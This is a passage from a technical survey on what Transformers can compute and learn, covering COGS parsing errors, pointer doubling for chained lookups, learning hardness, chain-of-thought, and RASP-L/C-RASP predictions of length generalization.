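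Bruns also imagined the ablation rather than running it, so the link between the program and the prediction is weaker than it first appears. The decoder in the printed code numbers the unmasked nouns from left to right. Without the masking rule, the baby would be candidate 1, the valve candidate 2 and the cake candidate 3, so the agent would still be right but the theme would be wrong. A slightly different program, which looks for the agent directly before the verb, would produce the nearest-noun error. Since nearly all the errors were in the agent, the evidence favours that variant over the printed program with one rule missing.

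Other mechanisms would produce the same mistakes. In most active training sentences, the agent comes directly before the verb, so its number is one less than the verb's, as in agent(2, 1). A decoder that had learned only this numerical pattern would write agent(5, 4) for the baby and the valve, and agent(8, 7) for the girl, the stool and the table. Those are exactly the observed errors, and the decoder would make them without matching sentence patterns. There is some evidence that models rely on the numbering, because the same kind of Transformer scored only 4.5% on this split when Wu and colleagues numbered the variables at random. Repeating the error analysis with random numbers or looking inside the trained models would help to separate the two explanations.

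The prediction could still have been wrong, because the models could have chosen the wrong theme as often as the wrong agent, or pointed to an arbitrary word. They did neither. The new split was a stronger test because nobody had used its sentences to form the hypothesis. (Bruns learned after writing the paper that a separate benchmark, SLOG, already included the same kind of sentence and that models did poorly on it.) An ablated construction is useful here because it suggests specific hypotheses about what a model does, even if several mechanisms fit the result.

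### What the program assumes

Bruns ran the program only in an interpreter, so its size as a network is unknown, and the two-layer baseline may be too small to run it. The position encoding and the interpreter also limit the length of the program's input.

The program's perfect lexical scores on ReCOGS are weak evidence of generalization. Its lookup table tags "hedgehog" as a common noun, and it treats all common nouns alike, so it handles the word equally well as a subject or an object. A trained model has to infer the category, sometimes from a single example. Bruns assumes that it can, citing evidence that large pretrained models encode parts of speech in their earliest layers, and concentrates on structure instead.

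Bruns wrote the patterns with the help of a published description of the COGS grammar. To show that a learner could in principle find them, the paper matches each pattern to a training sentence and measures how many training sentences are needed to cover every grammar rule. Ignoring differences between individual words, 21 well-chosen sentences are enough, while the median was 77 when the training data was randomly ordered. The parts of the grammar are therefore present in the data, much as the minimal SCAN program showed for its rules.

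The original COGS training sentences do not determine how general the masking rule should be. A version with an exception for subjects would fit them equally well but fail the object-to-subject split. The general rule is simpler because it has no exception, but the parity experiments gave little reason to expect training to produce the program with the simplest rules.

### Why a flat program is enough

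Kim and Linzen suggested that networks with a built-in tree structure might do better on the structural splits. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) takes a similar position in its title, although it describes the lexical splits as filling fixed templates. Bruns's program also fills fixed templates on the structural splits, and it gets almost everything right.

Flat rules can parse these sentences because of how the COGS grammar builds them. Each nested phrase or clause comes at the end of the one before it, so a program can process them from left to right without returning to an unfinished phrase. Every prepositional phrase also modifies the noun directly before it, so a parser never has to choose between two trees. In ordinary English, "the cookie on the mat beside the table" might mean that the cookie is beside the table, but in COGS the mat always is. Kim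 and Linzen note in an appendix that a finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory and no stack, can handle the recursive structures they test.

A high score on COGS is therefore weak evidence that a model represents sentences as trees. A better test would use sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped", in which each new clause interrupts the one before it. A reader has to remember three nouns and match them to the verbs in reverse order. Doing this at unlimited depth requires something like a stack. The COGS grammar doesn't generate such sentences.

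Low scores are also hard to interpret. Bruns takes the nearest-noun errors as a sign that the small trained models do not build trees, and the 13% on the recipient split also suggests this. A model that had learned to treat "the monkey in the container" as a single noun phrase could have reused the pattern it already knew for "gave the monkey a chalk". But people also make attraction errors, such as making a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of its subject. Bruns cites research suggesting that some of these human errors depend on distance in the sentence's tree, not the number of intervening words, so an attraction error alone does not show that the speaker, or the model, lacks a tree.

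## Chained lookups: short constructions that are hard to learn

Finding what the girl ultimately rests on in "a girl on the stool on the table" means following the chain from the girl to the stool to the table. Many questions have this form. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt stating that Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK. To name the country where Turing was born, a model has to look up the city and then the city's country.

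The general task is k-fold composition. Given a table with a value f(x) for every x, a model starts at some x, looks up f(x), looks up the result, and so on for k lookups. This is also called pointer chasing, because each entry points to the next. Some versions use a different table at each step.

### Eight lookups in three doublings

The obvious construction makes one lookup per layer, as the sequential parity programs do with bits, and so needs k layers. A method called pointer doubling needs only about log₂ k. Suppose that each position in the input stores one entry of the table. In every layer, each position attends to the position whose number it currently stores, and replaces its own number with the one it finds there. With a table of nine entries, this gives:

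| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (one lookup) | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| After layer 1 (two lookups) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 2 (four lookups) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| After layer 3 (eight lookups) | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Position 1 starts with 4. Position 4 holds 7, so after the first layer position 1 holds 7, which is two lookups from the start. Position 7 now holds 9, so after the second layer position 1 holds 9, four lookups from the start. Position 9 now holds 6, so after the third layer position 1 holds 6, eight lookups from the start. Following the original table one step at a time gives the same answer: 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 3, 8, 6. Ten layers would be enough for 1,024 lookups. The method works because every position, including those the query never visits,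 doubles the length of its jump in each layer.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) applies this idea to a decoder. In its task, one hop goes from a token to its most recent earlier occurrence, and then to the token after that. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer for one hop is "b". The second hop starts from that "b" and finds the "b" before it, which is followed by "c", so the answer for two hops is "c".

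The construction first builds the table of single hops. One layer gives every position a copy of the token before it, and a second layer finds the most recent position where this copy matches the current token. Each later layer doubles the jump length. The network needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or five layers for eight hops, with one head per layer and vectors whose size does not grow with the input. If k is not a power of two, the network combines jumps of different lengths, such as four plus one for five hops.

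Sanford and colleagues also prove that this depth is close to the minimum, assuming a widely believed conjecture about parallel computers. The conjecture is that machines with small memories need a number of communication rounds that grows with log N to tell a ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Recurrent networks do worse, because they need either k layers or a state that grows nearly in proportion to the input when k is small. Several substitutes for attention that require less computation have the same weakness, although *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes one that needs only about log k layers.

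### Trained models near the same threshold

Sanford and colleagues trained small decoders on sequences of 100 tokens, with the number of hops drawn at random from 0 to 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. Models with two, three, four, five and six layers did well on up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, respectively.

The model's attention patterns also resembled those in the construction. On one 16-hop input, a head in the first layer of the six-layer model attended to the previous token. Heads in the next five layers attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, compared with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the construction. A four-layer model that got 61% of tokens wrong on 16 hops had no such long jumps.

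Unlike the parity and SCAN experiments, this one produced trained models that look much like the hand-built solution. But it did not test generalization to longer chains, because the test sequences were no longer than the training sequences and needed no more hops. The training data also included easier versions of the task, and later work suggests including them was essential.

### What shallow models cannot compute

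Peng and colleagues prove a limit for a single layer. A prompt lists two tables, g and f, with n entries each, and the task is to compute f(g(x)). When the position that produces the answer attends to the entries of f, g(x) is not yet available there, so attention cannot select the right entry. It has to retrieve enough information to give the answer for any entry. Describing an arbitrary table takes n log₂ n bits, but H heads with output vectors of length d, at p bits per number, can retrieve only H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must fail on some prompts.

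For example, 12 heads with 64 numbers each at 16-bit precision can carry 12,480 bits, enough for a table of about 1,200 entries. With 2,048 entries, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 15% of random questions wrong. The argument does not apply to two layers, because the first can fetch g(x) and the second can use it.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the limit to decoders with more layers. They prove, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that L layers cannot compute a certain composition of L functions unless the model's size grows as a power of the input length. A small model with L + 1 layers can compute the same composition.

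Pointer doubling does not help a decoder here. Nearly every step depends on an extra number as well as the previous result, and those numbers come at the end of the prompt. Earlier positions in a decoder cannot attend to them, so they cannot compute the longer jumps in advance. An encoder can attend to the whole prompt from every position, so it needs only about log L layers.

The bound is very weak at realistic sizes. It requires H × d × p to be at most n^(1/256) for two layers, and an even smaller power of n for more layers. In the example above, H × d × p is over 12,000. Even for a much smaller model with H × d × p = 1,000, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it does not identify any prompt that an actual two-layer model would get wrong.

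Peng and colleagues rely on conjectures from complexity theory for models with any fixed number of layers. If these conjectures hold, a Transformer cannot reliably evaluate large circuits, or decide whether a series of allowed steps leads from a start to a goal, once the input is long enough. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings". *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, cites another worst-case bound on chained lookups in a single pass, which holds only if attention does not depend on the query.

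### Why the final answer gives so little signal

Despite these limits, a Transformer with about log k layers can express pointer doubling. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training finds it, using a task that mixes two kinds of table. The prompt supplies k tables, which change from one example to the next. Another k tables are hidden and stay the same throughout, so the model has to learn them from examples. The chain alternates between a hidden table and one from the prompt. A question in ordinary language might likewise combine a fact from the prompt (John plays quarterback) with one the model has to know already (a quarterback plays football).

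Each table is a permutation of N values. Wang and colleagues build a Transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers that solves the task exactly, for any hidden tables, when k is a power of two. The first layer applies the hidden tables, and each later layer doubles the number of lookups combined so far.

To see why the final answer is a poor teacher, imagine a model that already chains lookups perfectly and only has to learn the hidden tables. If it gets one lookup wrong, the random tables in the prompt carry the error to an unrelated value. Suppose the model has a share aᵢ of the entries in hidden table i right. Its accuracy on the final answer is then

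1/N + (1 − 1/N) × the product, over all k hidden tables, of (N·aᵢ − 1)/(N − 1).

With eight hidden tables of ten entries each, this gives:

| State of the eight hidden tables | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10% |
| All eight half right | 10.14% |
| One fully right, seven half right | 10.31% |
| Seven fully right, one half right | 50% |
| All fully right | 100% |

Correcting the rest of a half-right table raises accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points if the other tables are also half right, but by 50 points if they are already correct. Accuracy therefore rises noticeably only when the tables are almost entirely correct. Parity has the same problem.

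### Hardness in the statistical-query model

Wang and colleagues formalize this intuition in the statistical-query model, where a learner never sees individual examples. Each query returns only the average of some quantity over all examples, with a small error. Gradient descent roughly fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples. They prove that any such learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. Under the usual conversion from precision to sample size, this means exponentially many examples or exponential running time.

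A number of examples roughly proportional to k × N is enough to determine the hidden tables, and a learner with unlimited computing time could find them by trying every possibility, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data.

The theorem covers the whole class of functions that the hidden tables can define. It does not show that any one of those functions is hard to learn, because a learner could ignore the data and always output the same set of tables. That learner would be perfect on the function those tables define and fail on almost every other function in the class. Most hardness proofs have this form, so they can't rule out that training has a bias that happens to suit a given task. The theorem also does not cover Sanford and colleagues' task, which has no hidden tables and so is a single function for each k.

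*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where such a bias seems to help. The task uses a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start at one root. Given the last node of a path, a model has to write out the path from the root. The first step is the hardest, because finding the right branch seems to require tracing the path back from its last node, one lookup at a time. In earlier experiments, where the prompt contained the graph, Transformers failed even on small graphs.

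Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained a model to memorize a single graph, using examples of every edge in both directions and full paths to some of the end nodes. It then found the paths to other end nodes, even on very large graphs. The trained model had placed related nodes near each other in its embedding space, including nodes that never appeared together in training, so it could pick the right branch in roughly one comparison. The argument that learning to chain edges should take time exponential in the path length assumes that the model stores them as a plain lookup table, so it doesn't apply to this model.

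### Learning from easy and hard examples together

Easier examples remove the difficulty in Wang and colleagues' task. They train first on one-step chains, where a step uses one hidden table and one from the prompt, then on chains of two, four and so on up to k steps. At each stage the earlier layers already make the shorter jumps, so the next layer only has to learn to join two of them. They prove that gradient descent then learns the k-step task from a number of examples proportional to about k⁴N⁶. Doubling k therefore multiplies the number of examples by about 16, whereas under exponential growth it would square the number.

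Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for training on all the chain lengths at once, without separate stages. A layer gets almost no gradient while the layer before it is untrained, because the untrained layer spreads its attention evenly and passes on no information about the tables. The layers therefore learn in order even though the data are mixed.

These theorems are unusual because the trained weights come close to those of the construction. But part of the solution is built into the setting. The network has only attention layers, with one head each and fixed embeddings. Wang and colleagues also fix the value matrices, which determine what each head copies, to match the construction. They do this because the gradient for these matrices is zero at the start of training.

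They also tried a more standard Transformer, with learned embeddings and feed-forward layers, on four-step chains. It learned the task from 100,000 examples that mixed one, two and four steps, but failed when trained on four-step examples alone. The architecture was the same in both cases, and both training sets require the same function on four-step inputs, so the difference was in whether training could find that function. Including easier examples is a practical way to help training find it.

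### Writing down the intermediate steps

A single layer can follow a chain of k lookups if it writes down each result before making the next lookup, which takes about k tokens. The last token written determines where it looks next. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer must write at least k tokens unless its size grows with the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses the same task as an adjustable test of how many written steps a problem needs.

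| Type of model | What is enough for k lookups |
|---|---|
| Encoder | about log₂ k layers |
| Decoder, if every hop goes to an earlier token | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers |
| Decoder, with the prompt arranged as in Chen and colleagues' task | k + 1 layers |
| One layer with written steps | about k written tokens |

Training on written steps also improves the signal. In the eight-table example, each step has its own correct answer, so completing a half-right table raises accuracy on that step from 50% to 100%, regardless of the other tables. Wang and colleagues cite similar results from two groups, who proved that a one-layer Transformer can learn the parity of k bits from a polynomial number of examples if it trains on intermediate parities. However, this kind of training requires someone to supply the correct steps.

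As Peng and colleagues recount, Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that Transformers did badly on tasks such as multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles, and that performance fell quickly as the number of chained operations grew. The models they tested are now several generations old. Today's leading models routinely write long chains of intermediate steps, so the limits of a single forward pass constrain them much less.

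Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe natural-language results as mixed for chains without written steps. For models that do write steps, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies in which accuracy drops sharply as the chain gets longer. The paper's own tests of pretrained models used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This evidence does not show at what length, if any, the strongest models of late 2026 begin to fail.

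### Softmax Transformers that can run any program

A Transformer that writes out enough steps can be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Earlier proofs of this used hard attention to find the one place on a simulated memory tape where the machine was working. Softmax attention does this less reliably as the text gets longer.

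*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by simulating a different machine, the counter machine, which has a fixed set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. It is as powerful as a Turing machine, but a Transformer can simulate it by counting. Suppose the model writes "A+" whenever it adds 1 to counter A and "A−" whenever it subtracts 1. Counter A is above zero exactly when "A+" has appeared more often than "A−", which a head can check by averaging over all the tokens written so far. The latest token gives the machine's state, and the state and the zero checks together determine the next instruction.

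Without information about position, the method works only for inputs where only the number of each symbol matters or where the symbols come in a fixed order, so it cannot, for example, recognize palindromes. Jiang and colleagues prove that adding relative positions makes it work for all inputs.

The construction is also extremely slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) calculate in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the number of tokens it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps of the Turing machine it simulates. Jiang and colleagues prove that training on short inputs leads to correct behaviour on long ones, but their proof assumes an idealized learner that prefers simple programs in the counting language C-RASP, rather than gradient descent.

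### Reasoning that works beyond the training length

Kraus and colleagues use the same kind of idealized learner to ask which problems a model can learn to solve by written steps if it must also handle inputs longer than those in training. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, every problem with a suitable C-RASP program lies in TC⁰, the class that already limits Transformers without written steps. The extra power that written steps provide in theory therefore disappears when the model must also handle longer inputs.

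This result is compatible with that of Jiang and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. TC⁰ in its usual form allows a separate circuit for each input length. If the input is a single letter repeated n times, there is only one input of each length, so the circuit can store the answer, even for a problem that no computer could solve in general. For arbitrary inputs, Jiang and colleagues use a more general relative position encoding than the standard ones.

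Written steps still help with problems inside TC⁰, such as parity, which C-RASP cannot express without them. On the input 1101, Kraus and colleagues' program writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd". It stops when it has written one more token than there are 1s, and the last token is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare counts and look at the latest token.

Simulating a general computer is harder for two reasons. The model has to find particular places in a growing text, and it has to find the latest of several values written for the same place. Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each:

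- **Signposts.** Every memory cell gets its own unique token, so the model can find a cell by matching its name instead of its position. The vocabulary has to grow with the problem.
- **Recording changes.** The model writes "0 to 1" when a value changes, and writes no new value otherwise. If a cell has changed from 0 to 1 twice and from 1 to 0 once, it now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, without having to find the latest entry.

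They prove that the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine when given both signposts and recorded changes, using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time. They also trained ordinary Transformers from scratch on parity, Boolean formulas and sequences of permutations. These models did not generalize to longer chains of steps, but signposts and recorded changes improved their results. The same formats helped pretrained models, for example when code comments recorded how each variable changed. The theory led to useful changes in how the steps are written, but an improvement in these tests is much weaker than the guarantee for the idealized learner.

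### Testing a more realistic construction on Sudoku

Constructions usually assume more precise arithmetic than real models use, and Brösamle and Eckstein ask whether dropping this assumption gives better predictions about training. They build Transformers with softmax attention that simulate Turing machines while rounding their internal values. In the underlying hard-attention design, every number in the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1, and the right position always scores clearly higher than the others, so moderate weights are enough to make softmax behave like hard attention. However, depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the context length. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

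They also analyse a way of writing steps in segments. At the end of each segment, the model writes a summary, then continues with only that summary in view. The context then only has to be as long as the memory the computation needs, however many steps it takes.

To test these ideas, they trained small Transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku, which fills in cells one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole search in context failed beyond a certain context length.

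Both the old and new constructions predict this difference, but they imply different remedies for the failing models. The old constructions have a fixed size and need more precision for longer contexts, while the new ones need more layers and width. In the experiment, increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits had a negligible effect, but larger models did clearly better on long contexts.

The result modestly supports the more realistic construction. Larger models do better on many tasks for reasons unrelated to this theory, so the finding that extra precision did not help is more informative than the gain from size. The models also learned from complete written searches, so the experiment did not test whether they could learn the procedure from puzzles and solutions alone. Brösamle and Eckstein note that their theory still overestimates what models learn. It includes constructions for simulating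 finite-state machines without written steps, but Transformers are hard to train on this task.

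## Length generalization: predicting what is learned from what has a short program

Full RASP includes many programs that a Transformer can run but is unlikely to learn. If a smaller language contained only operations that Transformers learn easily, whether a task has a short program in that language might predict whether training will succeed. This idea has worked best for length generalization, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training.

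### The RASP conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed such a language, RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. They conjecture that a decoder that fits its training data almost perfectly is likely to length-generalize under three conditions:

- A single setting of the weights can compute the right next token at every input length.
- A short RASP-L program describes this computation.
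- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture assumes a simple model of training, in which Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights resemble compiled ones.

RASP-L mainly restricts what a program can do with positions. A program may check which of two positions comes first, or move one step forward or back, but it may not do other arithmetic, such as halving a position. Position vectors that support such arithmetic on 20 tokens may not support it on 50. RASP-L also limits numbers to small integers and, like RASP, has no loops.

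A model can copy "a c d b" by finding the current symbol in the prompt and writing the one after it. This method fails on "a a b a", because "a" is followed once by "a" and once by "b". The model has to keep track of its exact place in the prompt instead, which requires arithmetic that RASP-L does not allow.

Zhou and colleagues trained decoders from scratch on seven tasks. They could write short programs for four: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. Models generalized well to longer sequences on all four. Those trained to count out up to 50 numbers also counted out 100 almost perfectly, though not if all the training sequences had the same length. Zhou and colleagues found no simple program for parity, ordinary addition or copying with repeats, and models did not generalize on any of the three. On parity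 and addition, accuracy fell to chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

### Changing the format so that a short program exists

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to redesign the hard tasks, which is a stronger test than explaining known results. For parity, they labelled each bit and let the model write intermediate steps. The string 00110 becomes

a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d +

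where "+" means even and "−" means odd. The model starts with "+", writes the label of the first 1, flips the sign, and continues to the next 1. The last sign is the answer. Each step is now a short program, because the running parity is in the text and the labels replace arithmetic on positions. Some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, and all of them were when the training strings reached 40 bits.

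For addition, they labelled the digits and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9

The model writes the units digit first. To find the carry into the next column, it only needs the column it has just finished. There is a carry if the two digits there add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the model wrote 0. In the usual order, the first digit it writes can depend on every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. A RASP-L program for the usual order exists, but it is much longer.

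With labels, models generalized on random sums, which rarely have long chains of carries, whether they wrote the answer in normal or reverse order. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains, most reverse-order models were correct once the training sums were longer than 40 digits, while normal-order models did not generalize at all. Zhou and colleagues then trained normal-order models on data with carry chains of every length, which ruled out shortcuts that work only for short chains. These models generalized even on the sums with the longest chains.

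Intermediate steps can also hurt performance. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou and colleagues designed steps that seem natural to people but need a longer program than the task itself. Models that wrote these steps learned more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers. This result supports the conjecture over the simpler idea that writing more steps always helps.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture instead of the format. Its models repeat one RASP-L step, and the number of repetitions depends on the difficulty of the input. The paper gives such programs for parity, addition and copying. Trained only on final answers, the models generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines.

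*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that short programs may not be easy for large Transformers to learn. A small Transformer could plausibly find one by chance, but a large one with random starting weights would be likely to mix many computations chaotically. This is an expectation about how training begins, not an experimental finding. The short-program conjecture is also hard to apply in practice, because finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. That makes it hard to tell in advance whether the data are diverse enough.

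### C-RASP, a language of counts and comparisons

RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. This makes it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is precisely defined. Kraus and colleagues describe it as the standard formalism for studying decoders with softmax attention.

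A C-RASP program computes truth values and counts at every position. It can:

- test whether the current symbol is a given letter
- combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not"
- count the positions so far where some condition holds
- add, subtract and compare counts and constants.

The program accepts a string if its final truth value is true at the last position. As in the earlier constructions, attention heads can compute the counts and feed-forward layers can make the comparisons. This basic version of C-RASP corresponds to Transformers without position encodings. An extended version, for Transformers with learned absolute position encodings, can also look back a fixed distance or check, for example, whether a position is odd or even.

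Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep:

1. Subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets. Call the result the balance.
2. Check that the balance is between 0 and 4.
3. Count the positions so far that failed this check, and test whether that count is 0.
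4. Accept if step 3 gives "yes" and the balance is 0.

The program accepts (())():

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 4? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No failures so far? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accept? | no | no | no | yes | no | **yes** |

It rejects ((((())))), which is balanced but goes five deep:

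| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) | ) |
| Balance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 4? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No failures so far? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Accept? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | **no** |

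The count in step 3 depends on the counts in step 1, so the program has depth two, and a Transformer needs two layers to run it. The same program works for strings of any length.

Some tasks that look easier have no C-RASP program. One is deciding whether the last letter other than "e" in a string of a's, b's and e's is a "b". Another is copying arbitrary strings, because a program carries information from the first half of a string to the second only through a fixed number of counts and perhaps the last few symbols. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 20 counts carry about 200 bits, but copying a random 1,000-bit string requires all 1,000 bits. Addition is at least as hard as copying, because adding 0 to a number means copying it.

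### The idealized learner

Huang and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. To handle inputs up to a target length n, the learner considers Transformers that have room for n tokens and whose computation does not depend on where in that space the input begins. It keeps only those that give the right output on every input up to length n/2. From these it picks one with a complexity score within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up:

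- the number of layers and heads
- the number of bits of precision
- the sizes of the weights, embeddings and biases, and how many independent directions of information each head can copy
- a penalty for attention that depends only on the positions of two tokens.

The learner fits only inputs of length up to n/2, which leaves the lengths from n/2 to n for testing whether it generalizes. The factor of two is arbitrary, since the proof works for any training length that keeps growing as n grows.

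The last penalty deals with distances that never occur in training. If n is 100, the training inputs have at most 50 tokens, so no token attends to one 70 places back, and the data don't determine attention at that distance. This resembles the truth-table example, where no training row activated the unit for 111. Without a penalty, the learner might choose a Transformer with stray attention at long distances, which could cause errors only on longer inputs.

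The theorem states that if a task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the learner's choice is correct on all inputs up to length n. The program translates into an algorithm with a fixed complexity score that fits the data at every length, so the learner never needs a much higher score. Only finitely many algorithms score that low. Each incorrect one fails on some input, so once the training data include all those inputs, only correct algorithms remain. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the number of algorithms stays finite even though longer inputs need more position vectors. This step uses the penalty on long-distance attention.

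The exact class of tasks with this guarantee may be slightly larger than the class that the extended version of C-RASP can express. For tasks outside the exact class, such as arbitrary copying, the learner's solutions grow more complex without limit as the inputs get longer.

Gradient descent differs from this learner in several ways. It trains on a sample rather than on every input up to length n/2 (there are more than two quadrillion strings of a's and b's up to length 50). It adjusts one network from random starting weights and may get stuck before reaching a solution with nearly the lowest score, which the learner always finds. In standard training, people also fix the number of layers beforehand and don't penalize long-distance attention. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random starting weights have a similar effect to the penalty, because they tend to keep long-distance attention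 small when the vectors are wide.

Of the four claims at the start, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist and that enough data can identify the right function among simple solutions. But it assumes that training finds such a solution. Huang and colleagues chose this approach because guarantees for gradient descent on deep networks are hard to prove. According to Kraus and colleagues, a later extension called C\*-RASP gives a similar guarantee when the vocabulary also grows.

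### How well the predictions hold

Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training ordinary Transformers on inputs up to length 50 and testing them on inputs up to length 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models generalized to longer inputs when the task had a C-RASP program and failed when it didn't. The researchers also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. The models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers found a program and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. All these tasks lie in TC⁰, so that limit on what Transformers can express could not have predicted which tasks the models would generalize on.

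At that time, each regular language needed its own proof. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether it has a program in the basic version of C-RASP. The algorithm tries to reconstruct the state of the language's finite-state machine from counts that stay within fixed limits.

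Two similar languages show what this involves. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other of strings built the same way from ab and aabb. A running total for each string rises by 1 at each a and falls by 1 at each b.

In the language with bbaa, the total is −1 both after "b" and after "bba", but the next letter must be b in the first case and a in the second. A second count can distinguish these two positions. It goes up by 1 at every b that takes the total to −1 and down by 1 at every b that takes the total to −2, so it is 1 after "b" and 0 after "bba". It is back at 0 after every complete block.

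In the language with aabb, the total is 1 after both "a" and "aab", but another a may come next only after "a". A count that separates the two cases would have to change while the total rises to 2 and returns to 1. Nothing later in the block could cancel the change, because without such a count the last b is indistinguishable from the b in an ab block. The count would therefore keep growing over a long string of aabb blocks, and no fixed threshold could separate the two cases. The first language has a C-RASP program and the second does not. Trained Transformers' length generalization also differed sharply between the two languages.

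The algorithm adds such counts one at a time. The language has a program if the counts determine the machine's state before the algorithm runs out of useful ones, and otherwise it has none. The algorithm always stops because each new count must be independent of the earlier ones, and only finitely many counts can be independent. Yang, Veseli and colleagues also prove that every regular language in C-RASP can be built from brackets of limited depth, like those in the worked example.

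They then trained small Transformers on 125 regular languages, using 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols for each language. The models had to predict the machine's state after every symbol. In tests up to length 500, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. Training on ten times as much data made no difference on the 100 languages where they tried it. They found the same pattern on a further 50 languages with deeper nesting and training strings of up to 200 symbols.

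Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried at least 54 combinations of settings for each language and kept the one with the best accuracy on the longest strings. Their main results show the best of up to five successful runs, so the successes show what training can achieve under favourable conditions. The failures are more convincing, because even this selection did not produce a model that generalized. The trend also appears in averages over the successful runs.

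The test conditions also matched the theory closely. The models had no position encodings, and separators between symbols kept them from reading the latest symbol directly. Yang, Veseli and colleagues left out large language models because those models' results depend heavily on prompts and training data.

Other experiments fit C-RASP's predictions less well. According to Yang, Veseli and colleagues, Li and Cotterell (2025) found that Transformers consistently failed to length-generalize outside a smaller class of languages, those whose machine never returns to a state after leaving it. That would exclude even "ab" repeated any number of times. But they tested only three languages that are in C-RASP and outside the smaller class, and they trained their models on yes-or-no labels for whole strings. Such labels give less guidance than the state after every symbol, which may explain the disagreement.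 If so, C-RASP predicts what Transformers learn from detailed supervision better than what they learn from whole-string labels alone.

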